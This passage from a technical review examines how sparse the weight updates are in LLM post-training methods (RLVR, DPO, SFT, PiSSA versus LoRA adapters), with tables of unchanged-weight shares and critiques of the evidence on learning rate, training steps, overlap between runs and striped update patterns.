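Zhu and colleagues also tested their steering account with adapters. LoRA starts its product $BA$ from a random $A$ and a zero $B$, while PiSSA starts both from the top $r$ singular directions of the pretrained matrix and freezes the rest. The initial model is the same with both methods. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) notes that PiSSA also has as many trainable parameters as LoRA at equal rank, so the two are easy to compare.

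If RLVR updates weights away from their principal directions, PiSSA, an adapter that starts in those directions, should have no advantage over LoRA. Zhu and colleagues compared the two by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 200 steps at ranks 8, 32 and 64, with learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. They repeated the learning-rate comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at rank 64. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA in either model, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA stayed more stable. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapses to forcing updates into principal directions.

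Step size is a simpler possible cause. Write the top part of the pretrained matrix as $U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$. PiSSA splits the singular values evenly between its two matrices, starting $A$ at $\Sigma_r^{1/2} V_r^\top$ and $B$ at $U_r \Sigma_r^{1/2}$. For a gradient $G$, the first step of plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by about

$$-\eta\left(U_r \Sigma_r U_r^\top G + G\, V_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top\right).$$

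The singular values in $\Sigma_r$ multiply both terms. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compares PiSSA with an adapter that uses the same directions without this scaling, and proves that at the same learning rate PiSSA's first update is at least $\sigma_r$ times as large, where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value. Adam changes the exact factor, but the same step in $A$ or $B$ still changes the full matrix more when the starting matrices are larger. PiSSA could therefore collapse first simply because its updates are larger.

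The lack of a gain at lower learning rates avoids this problem, but it is weak evidence for steering, because we would also expect it if the choice of directions hardly mattered, as the random masks suggest. The adapters don't separate the two cases cleanly either. LoRA's random $A$ doesn't avoid the principal directions, and PiSSA can move out of them because the second term above reads from principal input directions but can write to any output direction. A better test would start adapters from the largest, smallest and random singular directions, scaled so that their first updates were equally large.

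TinyLoRA, a much smaller adapter, is a harder case for the steering account. It fixes the top singular directions of the pretrained matrix and trains only a short list of numbers $v_i$ that mix them:

$$\Delta W = U_r \Sigma_r \Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big) V_r^\top,$$

where the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Every update stays inside the principal subspace. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds its RLVR method on this adapter and notes that it can compress a learned update to a single trainable number. RLVR can apparently learn in the principal directions when it has no others, even if full training makes most of its changes elsewhere.

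## Whether the pattern holds across post-training methods

The studies so far support three claims: updates are sparse, separate runs change the same weights, and those weights lie in stripes. None of these guarantees the others. Two runs could each change 5% of a model's weights but have almost none of them in common, or they could change mostly the same weights, scattered evenly over every matrix. Researchers have measured sparsity for many training methods, but they have measured overlap between runs and looked for stripes for only a few.

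### Sparsity by method

The table gives the share of weights that stayed unchanged in public checkpoints. Mukherjee and colleagues used a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, while Zhu and colleagues used an exact bfloat16 comparison. REINFORCE++ is an RLVR algorithm, and ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage by adding a preference term to ordinary SFT.

| Method | Mukherjee and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
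|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.5%, 86.0% | 38.4% to 91.7% |
| DAPO | – | 61.7% to 79.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | – | 36.3% |
| PPO | 80.8% | – |
| PRIME | 77.0% | – |
| DPO | 81.4%, 95.2% | – |
| KTO | 81.2%, 96.0% | – |
| SimPO | 86.5% | – |
| ORPO | 76.9% | – |
| SFT | 6% to 15% | 0.6% to 18.8% |

Reinforcement learning and preference methods left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged in one study and 36% to 92% in the other. Much of the difference between these ranges comes from the tolerance used to count a weight as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues recounted twelve checkpoints with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, 50.4% to 87.6% of weights were unchanged. SFT changes far more weights under either tolerance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that 21.8% of weights were unchanged in Satori-SFT-7B, an SFT model trained on mathematics.

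Larger models tend to have sparser updates. DPO left 95.2% of weights unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model and 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. At the smaller tolerance, the figures were 87.6% and 76.0%. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, which would also make updates sparser.

UloRL-A3B has the highest figure in the second column, with 91.7% of its 30 billion parameters unchanged after GRPO. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 86.0%, is also a mixture of experts. Each expert learns from only some of the tokens, which might slow its changes, but neither checkpoint has a dense counterpart with the same training to compare it with. For vision-language models, the closest evidence is the masked training of Qwen2.5-VL in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, which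 tested whether the changed weights were enough for learning, not whether repeated runs change the same ones.

### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning mainly to the training data. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write answers, discarded the wrong ones, and trained it on the rest with SFT. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. RAFT++, which repeats the sampling and filtering during training, left 69.4% unchanged. Their example of DPO on unfamiliar data is Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They report that about 7% of its weights stayed the same (7.7% in their table, 6.8% in the text). By these figures, SFT can change as few weights as reinforcement learning does, and DPO can change as many as ordinary SFT.

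Mukherjee and colleagues' figure of 7% for Zephyr is probably wrong. Shiromani compared Zephyr with the SFT model its DPO stage started from and found 26% of the weights bit-identical. Allowing a tolerance can only raise that share, so the 7% can't come from comparing the same two checkpoints. Mukherjee and colleagues describe Zephyr as having skipped SFT, so they may have subtracted the pretrained Mistral model and counted the changes from both stages. Both studies found 76% of the weights unchanged in the Tulu 8B DPO model. Even at 26%, Zephyr's DPO update is much denser than Tulu's, but it also moved the weights further, by 0.14% of their size compared with 0.084%.

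The data explanation fits ORPO less well. The ORPO checkpoint in the table was trained from pretrained Mistral 7B, with no earlier SFT, on a fixed set of answers. Those answers should count as unfamiliar data, yet 76.9% of the checkpoint's weights stayed the same. In a related checkpoint, 53.2% were unchanged, still several times the share in most SFT models.

There is a mathematical reason for SFT on filtered answers to resemble reinforcement learning. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* shows that the expected SFT gradient on weight $i$ is

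$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\nu(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1\right) h_i\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers, $\nu$ is the dataset's, and $h_i$ is again the slope of the answer's log-probability. If the data are unfiltered samples from the model, the ratio is 1 for every answer and the expected gradient is zero.

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly a share $p$ of the time, and only the correct answers go into the dataset. The ratio is then $1/p$ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Because $h_i$ averages zero over the model's own answers, the gradient is $1/p$ times the reinforcement learning gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Both methods therefore initially push the weights in the same direction for that prompt. The ratio can be enormous for an answer the model would almost never write, so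 SFT on such answers has no similar link to reinforcement learning.

This explains the resemblance better than it explains the sparsity, since a smaller gradient needn't mean smaller steps under Adam.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) test the data explanation most directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small Llama students to match the next-token probabilities of larger teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the answers, and kept the learning rate, loss and number of steps the same.

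At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, between 85.3% and 89.6% of weights moved by less than $10^{-6}$. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, between 51.9% and 60.0% did. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own answers, the reverse of what the data explanation predicts. However, the teachers came from the same model family as the students, so the teachers' answers may not have been very unfamiliar to the students.

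### Learning rate and distance moved

If the learning rate matters this much, the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in public checkpoints could come largely from their training settings. Olmo-3-7B allows a comparison within one model family because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The table shows Shiromani's measurements for its post-training stages. Instruct and Think are separate pipelines, and RL-Zero is RLVR applied directly to the pretrained model. Distance is the size of the update relative to the weights.

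| Stage | Distance moved | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Instruct | 16.2% | 1% |
| SFT, Think | 15.0% | 1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 0.151% | 53% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.138% | 55% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.127% | 58% |
| RLVR after DPO, Instruct | 0.108% | 61% |
| RL-Zero, mixed data | 0.090% | 67% |
| DPO, Instruct | 0.088% | 67% |
| RLVR after DPO, Think | 0.081% | 68% |
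| RL-Zero, general | 0.064% | 72% |
| DPO, Think | 0.038% | 79% |

Across the nine DPO and reinforcement learning stages, the further a stage moved the weights, the fewer stayed unchanged, whichever method it used. This is partly arithmetic, because unchanged weights add nothing to the measured distance. But at a given distance, DPO left about as many weights unchanged as RLVR did. SFT moved the weights roughly 100 to 400 times as far as either method.

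The relation between how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how many it leaves unchanged depends on the base model. Zephyr moved about as far as the Olmo-3 instruction-following run, but 26% of its weights stayed unchanged, compared with 55% in the Olmo-3 run. When SFT of one model is compared with reinforcement learning of another, a difference between the base models can therefore look like a difference between the methods.

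Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO at matched learning rates, each for 600 steps with a batch size of 8. The distances below come from runs that kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, while the shares of unchanged parameters come from runs without one.

| Learning rate | Distance, SFT | Distance, DPO | Unchanged, SFT | Unchanged, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.13% | 0.032% | 99% | 99% |
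| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.60% | 0.29% | 90% | 91% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.7% | 3.0% | 36% | 37% |

Without a master copy of the weights, the learning rate determines which weights can move at all. This makes the result in the last two columns almost automatic, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the learning rate matters and the method doesn't.

The same problem may affect the distillation experiment. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a typical step is ten times the cutoff Piskorz and colleagues used, so nearly all weights would have counted as changed if they had been saved in 32-bit files. The reported 85% to 90% unchanged probably comes from bfloat16 weights, and it is close to what Shiromani found without a master copy. If Piskorz and colleagues also trained without a master copy, their sparsity figures are weak evidence of whose answers the student learned from.

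With a master copy, the method affects how far the weights move. SFT moved them four times as far as DPO at the lowest learning rate and 1.2 times as far at the highest. A GRPO run with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ moved them 0.034% in 150 steps. If steps go in random directions, distance grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. That product is the same for this run as for the SFT and DPO runs at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and GRPO moved the weights about as far as DPO and a quarter as far as SFT. The SFT steps probably pointed in a more consistent direction, though the GRPO run also used different data.

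*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) also found that SFT made much larger updates than reinforcement learning with the same learning rate, amount of data and number of epochs. Dropping part of the update clearly hurt the reinforcement learning model but had little effect on the SFT model. Much of the extra change in SFT was therefore unnecessary for the task. However, the two methods may have taken different numbers of optimizer steps on the same amount of data, because reinforcement learning usually samples several answers to each prompt.

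Between the shortest and longest of the nine small Olmo-3 updates, the distance rose fourfold and the share of unchanged parameters fell from 79% to 53%. If other models behave similarly, the fourfold increase in distance from switching from DPO to SFT at a fixed low learning rate might lower sparsity by about 25 percentage points. The gap between released SFT and reinforcement learning models is usually much larger than that, so higher learning rates and longer training probably account for most of it. However, the choice of learning rate isn't arbitrary, because Miahi and Belilovsky point out that the rates at which reinforcement learning stays stable also produce sparse updates.

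### The number of steps

Longer training also changes more of the weights. *Sparsity Curse* tracked PPO training in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and found that the share of unchanged weights fell gradually. Of the five RLVR checkpoints trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ProRL was trained for more than 3,000 steps and had 38.4% of its weights unchanged. The three trained on only mathematics or code had 45.5% to 53.8% unchanged.

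Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the effect of further training on sparsity fades, because 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps, over 20 times as many as PRIME had. But R1-Zero is also far larger than PRIME, so its sparsity is not enough to infer how thousands more steps would have affected PRIME.

The number of training steps also affects agreement between runs. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, matching the step counts of two Python runs raised the overlap of their main directions from 0.26 to 0.37 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 0.34 to 0.54 in SmolLM2-360M. Comparing methods without accounting for training length may therefore understate how much they agree.

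### Which methods change the same weights

The direct evidence that RLVR runs overlap in the weights they change comes from two Qwen base models. One is the model behind the five public checkpoints, and the other is Qwen3-4B-Base, which Zhu and colleagues used for their rotation experiment. For DPO, the evidence is two pairs of runs from one Llama model. The comparison of DPO with PRIME is the only published measurement of overlap between masks from a preference method and from RLVR.

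Shiromani reran the released DPO recipe for OLMo-2-1B twice, with the data in different orders, and found that nearly the same share of weights stayed unchanged. The share was 47.8% in one rerun and 47.9% in the other, compared with 47.9% in the released model. Shiromani didn't check whether the same weights changed in each run, and the learning rate, batch size and number of steps could determine this share even if different weights changed.

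Zhu and colleagues extended their analysis to six agents trained with reinforcement learning for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping, and to two preference models trained with DPO and SimPO. The main singular directions rotated only slightly, the singular values hardly changed, and the weights that changed tended not to be principal weights. They conclude that RLVR's optimization dynamics also occur outside mathematics and code.

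None of these tests measures agreement between repeated runs. Two models can both keep their singular values and avoid principal weights while changing different coordinates. Comparing the existing checkpoints could measure agreement, because three of the agents started from Qwen3-8B, three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both preference models from the same Llama model. The five RL-Zero runs would be an even better test, because they share a base outside the Qwen family and changed only 28% to 47% of its weights, so their overlap could be well above chance.

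Different post-training methods may change the same weights most if those weights have large gradients under many objectives. The Fisher study gives some reason to expect this. It ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by how strongly they affect the model's own answers, a measure that doesn't depend on any reward or teacher. The top 1% contained 47.4% of the weights with the largest reinforcement learning gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance.

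Sampling noise could produce part of that overlap. The study estimated each gradient from a limited number of answers, and the error is largest for the weights that affect the answers most. Those weights would rank high even if their true gradients were zero.

Training only the highest-ranked weights avoids that problem. Averaged over four seeds, training the top 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Random masks of the same size did much worse. But training weights with large gradients improves the model faster at any given learning rate, so the result doesn't show that full training with Adam would move these weights furthest.

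### Core regions in SFT

No one appears to have published a consensus map of repeated SFT runs. Ordinary SFT changed about 78% to 99% of the weights in the checkpoints above, so runs would agree on much of such a map by chance alone. The closest evidence is that SFT updates from different seeds share some of their main directions. *Sparsity Curse* argues, based on the cosine similarity of updates in each layer, that SFT models converge along shared directions while reinforcement learning models don't. If that holds generally, update directions agree more across SFT runs than across reinforcement learning runs, although the claim that updates occur in consistent locations is based on reinforcement learning.

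In *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, Wang, Liang and Peng (2025) avoid the density problem by looking only at the weights that changed most. For each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and conversation, they ran a short SFT from the same base model and marked the 1% of weights with the largest absolute change as the task's core region. They grouped two tasks together if their core regions had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.1. This threshold is about 20 times the overlap expected by chance (about 0.005), but two regions meet it when they share only 18% of their weights.

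The method then copies each task's core weights into a merged model and freezes them while training continues. With LLaMA-2-7B, its average normalized score was 7.21, compared with 6.58 for ordinary SFT on all tasks and 6.75 for the better of two staged schedules. The gain doesn't show that it matters which weights are frozen, because the main comparison has no version that freezes a random 1%.

The core region for each task comes from a single run. A Jaccard overlap of 0.1 between mathematics and coding would suggest a common region if two mathematics runs with different seeds overlapped by 0.12, but strongly task-specific regions if those two runs overlapped by 0.6. Without comparing runs on the same task, it is unclear how much of a core region is due to the task, the base model or the particular run.

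*Parameter Importance is Not Static* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used gradients to track which weights mattered during SFT and found that the set drifted during training. Updating the frozen set to follow this drift reduced forgetting more than keeping it fixed. A mask from a short early run may therefore miss weights that become important later. Separate runs could still agree, though, if their important weights drift in the same way. Lin and colleagues also measure the importance of weights from current gradients, whereas a change mask is based on their final values. Neither their method nor the earlier one requires repeating a task with another seed.

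### Stripes outside RLVR

Stripes appear in two of the agents, as well as in the five-run maps and the single masks from Llama and Mistral. Zhu and colleagues plot the changed weights in a planning agent's output matrix and a web-research agent's key matrix, and mark bands of frequent change outside the principal weights. Each plot comes from one matrix in one run. The paper shows no comparable masks for the DPO and SimPO models, and no stripes in SFT.

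Ordinary SFT changes most of the weights, which could hide any stripes in the mask. A short SFT run at a typical RLVR learning rate would leave enough weights unchanged to see them. If the stripes come from rounding, and the rows where they appear under RLVR contain unusually small weights, SFT should produce stripes in the same rows. If they come from the error signals in reinforcement learning, an SFT run on unfamiliar data could have them in different rows.

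### The evidence by method

In the table below, "partly shown" means the evidence is indirect or comes from single runs, and "untested" means no known study tests the claim.

| Method | Sparse updates | Runs agree more than chance | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, dense models | Shown | Shown, in two Qwen-based models | Shown in five runs of one model; partly shown in Llama and Mistral |
| RLVR, mixture-of-experts models | Shown, in two checkpoints | Untested | Untested |
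| Reinforcement learning for agents | Untested | Untested | Partly shown, in two matrices |
| DPO and other preference methods | Shown, with Zephyr as an exception | Shown for DPO, in one Llama model | Untested |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | Partly shown, depending on learning rate | Untested | Untested |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Shown, in two checkpoints | Untested | Untested |
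| SFT on other data | Contradicted at usual learning rates | Partly shown, for main directions only | Untested |
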